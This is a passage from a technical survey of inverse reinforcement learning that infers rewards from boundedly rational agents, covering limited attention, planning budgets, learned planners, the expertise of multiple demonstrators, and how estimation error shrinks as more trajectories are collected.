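VOR stands for "value of representation", V(s, π_C) is the reward that the policy earns on the real road, and the penalty |C| is the number of objects in the construal. A parked car well out of the way adds 1 to the penalty and nothing to the value, so the driver tends to leave it out of the construal.

Habit also affects what people notice. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice everywhere, and someone from southern California may ignore it. Banerjee and colleagues give each kind of object i a bias weight λᵢ, and the driver picks a construal with probability

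P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C)),

where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of that kind in C. Suppose a plan that allows for an ice patch is worth 95 and one that ignores it is worth 90. Noticing the ice costs 1, so it has a net advantage of 4, and an unbiased driver notices it 98 per cent of the time. With a weight of −10 for ice, the advantage becomes −6, and the driver notices the ice about once in 400 trips.

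The observer cannot see the construal, so the probability of a trajectory is a sum over all the construals that the driver might have had:

P(trajectory | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁, λ) Π π_C(a|s), summing over C and multiplying over the steps.

The observer then estimates the weights by maximum likelihood.

The driver keeps one construal for a whole trip, so a tally of moves loses information. Suppose a slow car matters twice on each trip, when the driver merges and again when the driver changes lanes. A driver who leaves the car out of the plan gets both manoeuvres wrong, and one who notices it gets both right. A driver who makes random errors will often get one right and one wrong. Over many trips, a driver who notices the car half the time and a driver who makes random errors could both get half of their manoeuvres wrong. The observer can only tell them apart by looking at whether the mistakes occur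 together on the same trip.

### Which biases show in the driving

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid. Reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward, hitting a cone subtracts 10, and hitting a parked car subtracts 100 and ends the trip. Ice has no penalty, but a car that drives onto it slips sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each with weights for ice, cones and parked cars drawn at random between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trajectories per driver, five in each of 25 scenarios. The estimates for ice and cones were close to the true weights over a wide range, while those for parked cars were the least accurate.

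Banerjee and colleagues explain that the stakes outweigh this bias. If a parked car blocks the way, a driver who overlooks it loses the 100 for the goal and another 100 for the crash. No weight between −50 and 50 can offset a difference of nearly 200, so every driver notices the car. If the car is out of the way, noticing it doesn't change the driving. The weight affects behaviour only in intermediate cases, such as when a slip on ice might carry the driver into the car. Overlooking a cone loses the driver only 10, so even a modest bias can decide whether the driver notices it.

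This explanation depends on the model's odd assumption that a driver's attention to an object responds to how bad overlooking it would actually be, as if the driver had already evaluated the object before deciding whether to notice it. Real drivers sometimes fail to see very important things, and the model can represent such a driver only with a very large negative weight.

An observer who assumes full attention could explain the same driving by an unusual preference, such as a liking for ice. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with 100 trajectories from a driver with a weight of −10 for ice and 10 for cones. They gave ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the true reward and let it fit two bonuses, one for driving on any ice and another for ice between cones, along with the rationality parameter, the discount factor and a rate of completely random moves. The fitted agent was still noisier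 than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The real driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted agent crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

They chose this scenario to show that such a failure can happen, so it is little evidence of how common the failure is. The two bonuses also left little room to adjust the reward. By Cao and colleagues' formula, a separate bonus for every move in every position could have matched how often the driver made each move, but it would be of little use on any other road.

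### Attention in real traffic scenes

Banerjee and colleagues ran a more realistic test on ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. A simulated driver replaced one car, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. A scene with 15 other vehicles has more than 32,000 possible construals, so the team allowed only construals with exactly one other vehicle, which left 166 across the ten scenes.

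They took a neural network that had already learned to drive and hid all but one of the other vehicles from it, so they did not need to train a new policy for each construal. In one highway scene, the network drove almost as well when it saw only the car ahead as when it saw everything. When it saw only a car behind, it drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

The three bias weights in this test concerned how far a vehicle was from the driver's line of travel, how much its heading differed from the driver's, and whether the two were approaching each other. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers and reliably recovered the weights from 80 trajectories per driver, the fewest with which the method worked well.

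In both tests, the observer knew the true reward, and the drivers were simulated with the observer's own model. The results therefore show that the trajectories contain enough information to infer attention if the model is right, but not that people choose what to notice in this way. People can also shift their attention during a trip, which the model doesn't allow. If the reward were unknown, the observer might not be able to tell whether a driver who crossed ice next to parked cars overlooked the ice or cared less about a crash. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring reward and attention together to future work.

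*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) had already attempted this in a simpler setting. It used mazes with blocks that looked solid but had passages through some of their squares. The simulated agent either knew about all the passages or treated every block as solid. One agent preferred a pink goal but did not notice the passages, so it could reach pink in only one of three mazes and went to a yellow goal in the other two. An observer that assumed the agent noticed every passage confidently concluded that it preferred yellow. An observer that inferred the reward and the agent's construal of the maze together concluded that it preferred pink, as did 70 of 100 human participants. In the three easier cases, at least 98 of the 100 answered correctly. The joint inference was manageable partly because there were only two possible construals.

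Economists have another model of limited attention, called "rational inattention". Rawat and Rust mention a 2020 version of inverse reinforcement learning that uses it, in which the agent incurs a penalty for getting information about the state. Such an agent can see everything vaguely, whereas a construal contains an object completely or not at all.

### How long the agent thinks

An agent can also notice everything but still stop planning too soon. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that the Boltzmann model does not account for how hard it is to work out an action's value. In their example, an agent walks to an orange star in one maze but settles for a blue star in another, where the orange one is no further away but harder to find. No reward function makes both choices optimal, but an agent that can look only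 a few moves ahead would make both.

Their model lets the agent's planning procedure run for a limited number of steps b, the inference budget, which can vary from one decision to the next:

P(a | s) = Σ p(b | agent) π(a | s; r, b), summing over budgets b.

The observer looks for the reward r and the budget distribution for each agent that best explain the recorded actions. Running the planner separately for every budget would take too long. Jacob and colleagues therefore use planners that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time, so a single run up to the largest budget also gives the answer for every smaller one.

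An agent with a small planning budget can look impatient. Suppose the woman is two blocks from the doughnut shop and six from the café, and she goes for doughnuts. A good enough café would change her mind if she is impatient, but not if she only considers places within four blocks. An observer can therefore distinguish the two by watching where she goes as the café improves or her starting point changes. The word "horizon" can be confusing here because *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* uses it for the discount factor, which measures impatience.

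Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in mazes with five exits, each with an unknown reward. They recovered the budgets almost perfectly, whereas a Boltzmann model assigned all five agents roughly the same rationality parameter. In positions the observer had not seen, the budget model predicted 44 per cent of moves correctly and the Boltzmann model 20 per cent. They attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred exit rewards, which would mean that the budgets were easier to learn than the rewards. But the agents chose partly at random, so even a perfect model would have missed some of their moves.

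The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes one of three colours and another has to pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if "purple" would fit one of the other patches better. Here the budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret or choose words. The model inferred that the least successful pairs used words only literally, while better pairs sometimes reasoned about each other. It identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a Boltzmann version (83.9 per cent) or a purely literal listener (83.3 per cent). Grouping the rounds by difficulty instead lowered the model's score to 82.7 per cent, below that of the literal listener.

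In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player searches. Jacob and colleagues estimated a separate distribution of budgets for each group of players. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, although the model did not require this. This pattern is better evidence for the model than its predictive accuracy. The model predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best rival model that varied how heavily the search relied on habit, and 42.1 per cent for a model without search.

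Thinking time is also evidence of effort. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) sets its search length at each move in proportion to the time a person would probably spend on it. A record of thinking times as well as moves could help an observer tell a hasty mistake from a considered preference.

### Planning, acting and planning again

Many people plan a few steps, carry them out and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that does this in a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. Each time it plans, the agent draws a random search budget and searches for a route, guided by a rough estimate of the distance to its goal. When the budget runs out, it follows its partial plan. It may therefore use its only key on a nearby door and then discover a second locked door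 in front of the gem.

The observer reweights its hypotheses after each move, but here each hypothesis includes a partial plan as well as a goal. The observer extends a plan only when it runs out, which avoids solving the whole maze in advance for every possible goal.

The replanning model differs most from a Boltzmann model when the agent turns back. In one trajectory, the agent picked up a key, walked on and then went back for a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. The replanning model and eight human observers switched to the blue gem as the likely goal. The Boltzmann model still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely error. Over ten trajectories, the replanning model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

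Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, the replanning model ranked the right gem first 74 per cent of the time. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did so 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but only because its calculation had not converged. A version given the states the agent would visit reached 80 per cent. After the first quarter of the trajectory, however, that version scored only 44 per cent, while the replanning model was already at 74 per cent. The replanning model was also faster, averaging under a second per step compared with seven seconds for the version given the states.

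*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) added slips of action and confused goals to the model. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house has probably made a slip, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop first has probably failed to plan. In one trajectory, the agent uses up a key and locks itself out of reach of the red gem. Eighteen people recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. At that moment, a Boltzmann model assigned a lower probability to red and a higher one to yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. When the agents made only slips, though, models with only random action errors matched people's judgments slightly better than the full model did.

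### Recent work and the choice of environment

The replanning model needs a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) keeps the limited search but allows an open-ended range of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies a similar idea to robots that learn a task from one to three demonstrations. An AI model that handles images and text proposes short programs that describe the task, and a planner scores how rational the demonstrations would be under each program. The robots' success rate in new layouts was higher than that of methods without this scoring, by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three.

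Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, ask which environments reveal how an agent plans. Their simulated agents click on the points of a branching tree to uncover rewards and then choose a path. An observer tries to infer whether an agent looks one, two or three steps ahead. The observer does no better than chance in a tree with two levels, but is right 72 per cent of the time in a tree with six. When the agent's memory is also unknown, the observer identifies the right combination of foresight and memory 17 per cent of the time with two levels, which is again chance, and 88 per cent of the time with five.

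Dubey and colleagues also report that the simplest agents are identified perfectly in the two-level tree, and suggest that small environments are good enough for simple strategies. But their figures point to an observer that always names the simplest combination. With six equally likely combinations, that observer would be right about every simple agent and wrong about all the others, which gives the 17 per cent overall accuracy they found.

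A planning depth inferred in one task may not apply to another. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) found that a model looking one step ahead fitted people's moves in unfamiliar games slightly better than one looking three steps ahead. The difference largely disappeared near the end of a game, so late moves are weak evidence of depth. In a game that van Opheusden and colleagues studied in 2023, people looked four to six moves ahead, and further with more expertise. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that language models playing the same game searched considerably less deeply than people did. It measured depth from the models' written reasoning instead of inferring it from their moves, which is more direct if the models choose their moves using the search they write down.

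Most of these methods hold one half of the explanation fixed while they infer the other:

| Work | Reward or goal | Limit on attention or planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Known | Inferred |
| Rane and colleagues | Inferred | Inferred, from two possibilities |
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Inferred | Inferred |
| Jacob and colleagues, colours | Being understood, assumed; word meanings learned | Inferred |
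| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Value of positions learned first, then fixed | Inferred |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Inferred, from a short list | Fixed in advance |
| Alanqary and colleagues | Inferred, from a short list | Fitted to human observers' judgments |
| Zandonati and colleagues | Inferred | Fixed in advance |
| Dubey and colleagues | Known | Inferred |

Even when an observer fits the reward and the planning horizon together, the horizon that works best may not be the agent's own. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that with few demonstrations, assuming a shorter horizon can yield a reward that works better in states the agent never visited. The best horizon therefore depends partly on the amount of data, so a short one is not by itself evidence that the agent was short-sighted.

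## Learning how agents plan from many tasks or many people

All the methods so far can find only failings the observer thought of in advance, so they would attribute a superstitious fear of bridges to noise or taste. With enough data, an observer might instead learn how the agent plans, much as a neural network learns to recognise faces without a list of what makes a face. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 on simulated agents.

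### Assumptions that make a planner learnable

Even unlimited data cannot separate reward from planner without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues look for a few weak ones. They assume that the agent plans the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. This excludes a planner that has memorised a separate walk for every town only if the observer also limits the planner's complexity. Such a limit can exclude thousands of memorised walks while allowing a short rule that applies everywhere, such as "divide a reward d steps away by 1 + d".

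A planner that seeks the worst outcome is just as short as one that seeks the best, so the reversed explanation remains possible. Shah and colleagues offer two ways to exclude it: the observer can assume that the agent is close to optimal, or can use some tasks where the agent's reward is already known. If the café is known to be worth 10 in a hundred towns and the woman keeps walking to it, she is not seeking the worst outcome. With known rewards, the observer could also recognize an agent that does seek the worst outcome, whereas an observer who assumed near-optimality would get that agent's wishes backwards.

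The assumption of a constant planner can fail even within one task. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot collects some demonstrations, then asks the person to give more while paying attention to particular features. Someone asked to watch out for a vase, for example, will probably steer around it more carefully than before. The method therefore keeps a single reward but gives each feature its own rationality parameter, which it raises for the features the robot asked about.

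### Two ways to train the planner

Shah and colleagues represent the planner as a value iteration network. The network updates each square's value from those of its neighbours for ten rounds, much like ordinary value iteration, but uses adjustable weights instead of a fixed update rule. The weights can represent, for instance, an agent that underestimates how often it slips. Because the network is differentiable, the observer can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted actions, and adjust either one to better match the observed actions.

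When some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. Train the weights on the tasks with known rewards until the network's policies match the agent's.
2. Freeze the weights. In each remaining task, adjust a guess at the reward until the network's policy matches the agent's.

When no rewards are known, the method relies on the agent being close to optimal:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, compute the optimal policies, and train the network to reproduce them.
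2. Hold the weights fixed and infer a first set of rewards from the agent's policies.
3. Adjust the weights and the rewards together to improve the match.

The network can learn the agent's biases only in the last step. Gradient descent moves in small steps and tends to settle near its starting point, so a network that starts as a maximiser will probably not end up as a minimiser.

### Results on twelve kinds of agent

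The test used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. A move sometimes took the agent sideways instead of in the direction it chose. Six agents chose the action that looked best to them: an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that planned only a few steps ahead, one that overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and one that underestimated it. Six more agents were noisy versions of these and chose actions by the Boltzmann rule.

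The observer received 8,000 demonstrations for each kind of agent. Each demonstration was a complete policy, giving the agent's choice in every square, so it contained far more information than a single walk. The method with known rewards trained on 7,000 of these demonstrations and inferred the reward behind each of the other 1,000.

To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for it and measured what percentage of the achievable true reward the plan collected. The table gives the average percentages, along with separate averages, calculated from their results, for agents with and without noise. For the two fixed assumptions, they trained the same kind of network on optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, so that the type of planner would not affect the comparison.

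| What the observer does | All twelve agents | Six without noise | Six with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes optimality | 67.0 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Learns both, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Uses an exact planner for a near-optimal agent | 71.9 | 95.8 | 48.1 |

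On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. But on the agents without noise, learning the planner from known rewards did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of those six agents were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that if the agent eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can still identify that square, and a plan that goes there and stays collects nearly all the available reward. A bias that affects only the route then lowers the score very little.

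Much of the advantage of learning therefore comes from not having to know whether the agent is noisy. An observer who knew this and chose the better fixed assumption for each group would average 85.7 per cent, within a point of the method that starts from an optimal planner. The method with known rewards is still almost four points ahead of that observer, mainly because it does better on the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It recovered 98.5 per cent of the reward for the naive ones and 98.8 per cent for the sophisticated ones, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 per cent when the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality.

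### Good predictions from a useless reward

Without the optimal starting point, the observer recovered almost none of the reward, but it predicted actions more accurately than the other versions for all twelve kinds of agent. To test prediction, Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and had each version predict the agent's next action. Accuracy was 62 to 73 per cent without the starting point and 56 to 64 per cent with it.

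The planner and reward that it found worked well together, but the reward was useless with any other planner. Its score was exactly 2.6 per cent for every kind of agent, so the inferred reward apparently contained no information about the agent that an optimal planner could use. An observer choosing between models by how well they predict behaviour would have picked this one.

The same observer would have rejected the model that recovered the most reward from optimal agents. In that model, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation, a smoothed version of value iteration. It recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward but predicted only 26 per cent of the agents' actions. Accuracy understates how good the predictions are, because a square often has several equally good moves, but that applies to every version.

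### The price of a learned planner

Using a learned planner lowers the observer's score from this 98.1 per cent. On the same optimal agents, the network reached 86.9 per cent with known rewards and 88.5 per cent when it started from an optimal planner. (The paper's text gives 86.2 per cent for the latter, but the full results list that figure for a variant that updates the planner and the rewards in turn instead of together.) Part of the loss may come from the ten rounds of updating, which carry information about a reward only a limited distance across the grid.

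The exact planner was wrong about five of the six agents without noise but still averaged 95.8 per cent on them, about nine points more than any network. On Boltzmann-rational agents, it fell to 8.7 per cent. An observer that assumes the agent rarely makes mistakes has to interpret each mistake as a preference. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers would need a compromise between learning everything and assuming a particular bias, at least until trainable planners improved. They did not report results for an exact planner designed for noisy agents, which would have been the fairest comparison for the learned planners.

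### From behaviour straight to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, infer rewards without learning a planner. Their observer also starts with tasks whose rewards are known, but trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour. In a rerun of the benchmark with 5,000 training tasks and 2,000 for validation, this method came close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of agent, and it matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards on every one. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the older method was limited by having to approximate the planner first and then work backwards through the approximation.

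They also prove that with unlimited training data, and a network flexible enough to represent the answer, the output converges to the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Suppose half of the training agents who stop for doughnuts value the café at 20 and the other half at 0. For a new agent who stops, the network will answer 10. The behaviour itself is still ambiguous, and the training tasks act as the prior over its possible explanations.

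In tests with a simulated robot arm, the behaviour could be misleading. In one test, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of its goal. Methods that treated this as an attempt to reach the goal left a newly trained arm further away than it started. Schwarzer and colleagues' network was trained on 1,280 other tasks with 10,000 labelled positions each, and an arm trained on its inferred reward closed 93 per cent of the distance on average, compared with 96 per cent for the true reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled positions each, this fell to 50 per cent. In another test, the arm only gestured towards the place where an object should go. The method inferred a reward for picking up the object and moving it there, which worked nearly as well as the true reward (82 per cent against 90).

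The labels came from the simulator, which knows every reward. For people, someone has to supply them, perhaps by paying volunteers for a stated result. The method also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour, and a person who plans carefully for a cash prize may plan differently when choosing lunch. It can fail if the labelled positions don't cover everything the trained arm might try, because the inferred reward can then have a false peak that the arm learns to exploit. The observer learns what the agent wants but not how it plans, which helps little in predicting the agent's next mistake.

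### Learning who is good at what

Instead of many tasks by one agent, the observer may have records of many people doing the same task with unequal skill. If they all want the same thing, comparing them can help show which actions are mistakes. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that each agent i follows a good policy π, which all the agents share, with probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise acts at random:

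πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/(number of actions).

The observer fits the shared policy and everyone's expertise ρᵢ together by maximum likelihood. Suppose a corner has four exits and the shared policy always turns left. A walker with expertise 0.8 turns left 85 per cent of the time, and one with expertise 0.2 turns left 40 per cent of the time. But the same frequencies fit a shared policy that turns left 85 per cent of the time, with expertise 1 for the better walker and 0.25 for the other. The walks at this corner therefore determine only the ratio of the two walkers' expertise.

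Beliaev and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by linking people's expertise at different corners. They assume that each state calls for certain skills, that each person has a certain amount of every skill, and that expertise depends on how well the two match. The observer then cannot lower everybody's expertise at one corner without changing it at others that need the same skills. They prove that the policy is unique if the observer knows which skills each state requires and these overlap enough, a condition that is easier to meet with more people. In practice, the observer has to learn the skills from the data too.

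Making expertise depend on both the person and the situation also makes it possible to give more weight to people who avoid a bias in situations that invite it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns the human ratings used to train language models, criticizes methods that adjust rationality only to the situation, because they give less weight to every answer in such a situation, including those of people who avoided the bias.

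Beliaev and colleagues tested their method on human data. In a robot task, six people guided an arm to put a square nut on a rod. A policy learned using estimates of each person's expertise averaged a 66.4 per cent success rate over seven selections of the data, compared with 61.6 per cent for the best method that ignored which person gave each demonstration. With all six people's data, both reached 78 per cent. In chess endgames, the method was not given the players' ratings but ranked five rating groups in the right order, with scores from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest. The top two groups differed by only 0.0001, so their order is weak evidence.

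The model cannot represent bias, because it treats every mistake as a random action. If everyone in town gives in to the doughnuts, the inferred good policy will include stopping at the shop, and a walker who resists will look less expert. The method also recovers a policy, not a reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) extend the idea to rewards in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. They model each agent as acting on the shared reward r plus a personal deviation εᵢ, with its own rationality parameter βᵢ. The deviation can represent a systematic error, such as overrating one corner of a map. With five simulated agents and 40 trajectories from each, plans based on the inferred reward did 30 per cent better on average than those from standard inverse reinforcement learning.

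This method cannot detect an error that everybody makes either. If all the agents overrate doughnuts by 2, their behaviour is equally well predicted by a shared reward that is 2 too high for doughnuts and no individual deviations. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large deviations because otherwise the observer could set the shared reward to zero and explain each agent separately. This penalty favours the explanation with no deviations. They do not guarantee that the method finds the true reward.

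### Knowing which policy is the good one

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) allows for mistakes that are not random. Its agents all mix the same good policy with the same bad one, in different and unknown proportions. The observer trains a network to guess which agent produced each recorded step. If Alice follows the good policy 90 per cent of the time and Bob only 10 per cent, a step that the network confidently attributes to Alice probably came from the good policy.

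The records fit equally well if Alice is the bad agent and Bob the good one. This is a version of the reversed explanation, and the method sometimes settles on it. Pan and colleagues solve the problem by asking an expert to label a few steps as good or bad. They used five labels in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. So little outside information is enough because the observer has already narrowed the possibilities to two opposite explanations.

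The method needs agents of clearly different skill. With six simulated agents whose proportions of good steps ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the errors in the estimated proportions were below 0.004. When all six proportions lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors were between 0.03 and 0.13, in some tasks as large as the proportions. In a second stage, a new agent practises in the environment while the observer keeps refining the estimates. This stage corrected most of the mislabelled steps.

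### Putting a limit on each agent's losses

An observer can also use weaker agents without modelling their mistakes at all. To limit how much better a perfect planner's choices can be than the alternatives, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add agents that are known to lose at most a certain amount compared with that planner. Suppose the perfect planner eats at the café, and a friend with the same tastes, who never loses more than 1 point, eats doughnuts. The café is then better than the doughnuts by at most 1. In general, a reward stays in the feasible set only if the first agent is optimal under it and, from every state s,

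V(s) for the optimal agent − V(s) for agent i ≤ ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is the most that agent i can lose.

The observer learns something new only if the weaker agent behaves differently from the optimal one. The limit on the weaker agent's loss must also be fairly tight, because if that agent could lose any amount, the observer would learn nothing from how its behavior differs. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the narrower set of possible rewards can require more data, especially when the weaker agents vary their actions a lot.

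In many settings no agent is optimal, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a perfect planner. It keeps only the rewards under which every agent's loss, compared with optimal behavior, is within the limit stated for that agent. Adding an agent never enlarges this set, and always shrinks it if the new agent takes actions that no earlier agent took and has a small enough limit.

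Suppose the way to the café has two shortcuts, each worth 1. Alice knows only the first and Bob only the second, so each of them loses 1 per trip. An observer who pools their walks and fits one Boltzmann-rational agent sees each shortcut taken half the time, and concludes that both are worth nothing. Now suppose the observer doesn't know the first shortcut's value x or the second's value y, but knows that neither walker loses more than 1 per trip. Since Alice misses the second shortcut and Bob misses the first, x and y are each at most 1.

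These limits still allow x = y = 0, and even some negative values. From the remaining rewards, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues pick the one that puts the observed agents furthest ahead of a baseline agent known to be worse than them. If the baseline is a walker who knows neither shortcut, Alice and Bob are ahead by (x + y)/2 on average. This lead is largest at the true values, x = y = 1.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each agent knew how to use only one portal. They measured how much the truly optimal behaviour would lose under the inferred reward. The loss was 0.389 with one agent and 0.043 with twenty, although no agent was better than the first. The loss for a maximum entropy method that fitted one reward to the pooled data fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a small language model, each of five agents could use one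 of five arithmetic tools. The model learned to prefer a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one agent and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The observer does not need to know why an agent falls short. The cause can be ignorance, impatience or superstition, even if every agent shares it, as long as the agents do not lose too much reward. But the limits on these losses are measured in units of the reward the observer is trying to find, so somebody has to know roughly how much the agents' mistakes matter before knowing what the agents want. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. For example, if the observer believed that Alice loses at most half a point, the observer would have to conclude that the second shortcut is worth no more than 0.5. When the limits are unknown,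 Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the results hold on other data.

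## How accuracy changes with the number of trajectories

With more trajectories, an observer may become more accurate, stay exactly as uncertain as before, or become increasingly confident in a false conclusion. The outcome depends less on the number of trajectories than on the planner the observer assumes the agent uses and the situations in which the agent is observed.

### Four measures of accuracy

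The simplest measure of accuracy is the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, usually the largest difference over all states and actions. The observer first has to fix the scale of the reward and remove any potential-based shaping, because otherwise two rewards that produce identical behaviour can be far apart.

An observer who compares a short list of explanations can use the posterior probability of the true one instead. Each recorded choice changes the log odds between the true explanation and a rival. The average change in favour of the truth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

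KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], summing over the actions a,

where p is the probability of each action under the true explanation and q its probability under the rival. The divergence is zero if both explanations predict the same behaviour, and positive otherwise.

Many rewards are consistent with a perfect planner's behavior, so the observer estimates a set of rewards, and the error can be measured as the distance between that set and the true one. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. Suppose doughnuts are worth 6, the café is worth at most 10, and a perfect planner with γ = 0.9 walks past the doughnut shop to the café two blocks on. The café must then be worth at least 6/0.81 ≈ 7.4. An observer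 who wrongly believes the café is three blocks on would conclude that it is worth at least 6/0.729 ≈ 8.2. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is about 0.8, all of it due to the observer's mistake about the café's location.

For an assistant, the important measure is the loss from acting on the inferred reward. If the café is really worth 10 and the observer infers 8, an assistant at the shop door values the café at 6.5 and still walks on, so the woman loses nothing. If the observer infers 7, the assistant values the café at 5.7 and stops for doughnuts, and she loses 2.1. Metelli and colleagues prove that a small error in the reward guarantees a small loss, up to a factor proportional to the number of steps in an episode. The reverse does not hold, since inferring 8 instead of 10 causes no loss. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi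 (2022) divide the loss by the gap between the best and worst policies, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible.

### Error that shrinks with data

When the observer knows the agent's planner and each choice carries some information about the reward, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. The example of the woman at the door of the doughnut shop shows why.

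Let D be the amount by which walking on is worth more to her than stopping, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−βD)) be the probability that she walks on. Write x = 1 if she walks on and x = 0 if she stops. The slope of the log-likelihood of one choice, as D changes, is β(x − p). At the true D this slope averages zero, and its variance is

I = β² p(1 − p),

which statisticians call the Fisher information of one choice. Over n independent choices, the slope L′(D) of the total log-likelihood has variance nI, and its own rate of change is −nI. The maximum likelihood estimate D̂ is the point where the slope is zero, so near the truth

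0 = L′(D̂) ≈ L′(D) − nI (D̂ − D), which gives D̂ − D ≈ L′(D)/(nI).

The standard deviation of the right-hand side is √(nI)/(nI) = 1/√(nI).

With D = 2.1 and β = 1, p is 0.89 and I is 0.097, so the standard error is about 3.2/√n, where n is the number of visits to the door. The error is 0.32 after 100 visits and 0.16 after 400, so halving it takes four times the data. A walk that avoids the doughnut shop doesn't add to n and contributes nothing to this estimate.

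A more decisive agent is harder to measure. If walking on were worth 10 points more than stopping, she would stop about once in 22,000 visits, and the standard error after 100 visits would be about 15 points. Banerjee and colleagues' simulated drivers revealed so little about their attention to parked cars for the same reason. They almost never overlooked a parked car when it mattered.

The formula is also an approximation that relies on n being large. After ten visits, there is a 31 per cent chance that she has walked on every time, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of D is infinite. A prior, or a limit on the size of the reward, prevents this.

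But those ten visits are nearly enough for an assistant that only needs to know which meal she prefers. It has about a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing the wrong meal, which happens only if she stopped on more than half of the visits or if it guesses wrong after a tie. The loss from acting on the inferred reward can therefore become negligible with far fewer trajectories than it takes to infer the reward accurately.

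With several unknown weights, the single number I becomes a matrix, and some combinations of weights are easier to learn than others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the squared error with each combination weighted by how strongly it affects behaviour. For an agent with d feature weights and β = 1, in an environment without randomness, this error averages about d/n after n trajectories. The divergence between the true and inferred distributions over whole trajectories averages d/(2n), so three weights and 100 trajectories give about 0.015. Earlier analyses guaranteed only that the excess loss falls as 1/√n, with a factor that grows with the square of the trajectory's length. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat their rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors in this setting, even if it is given a rough estimate of the weights at the start.

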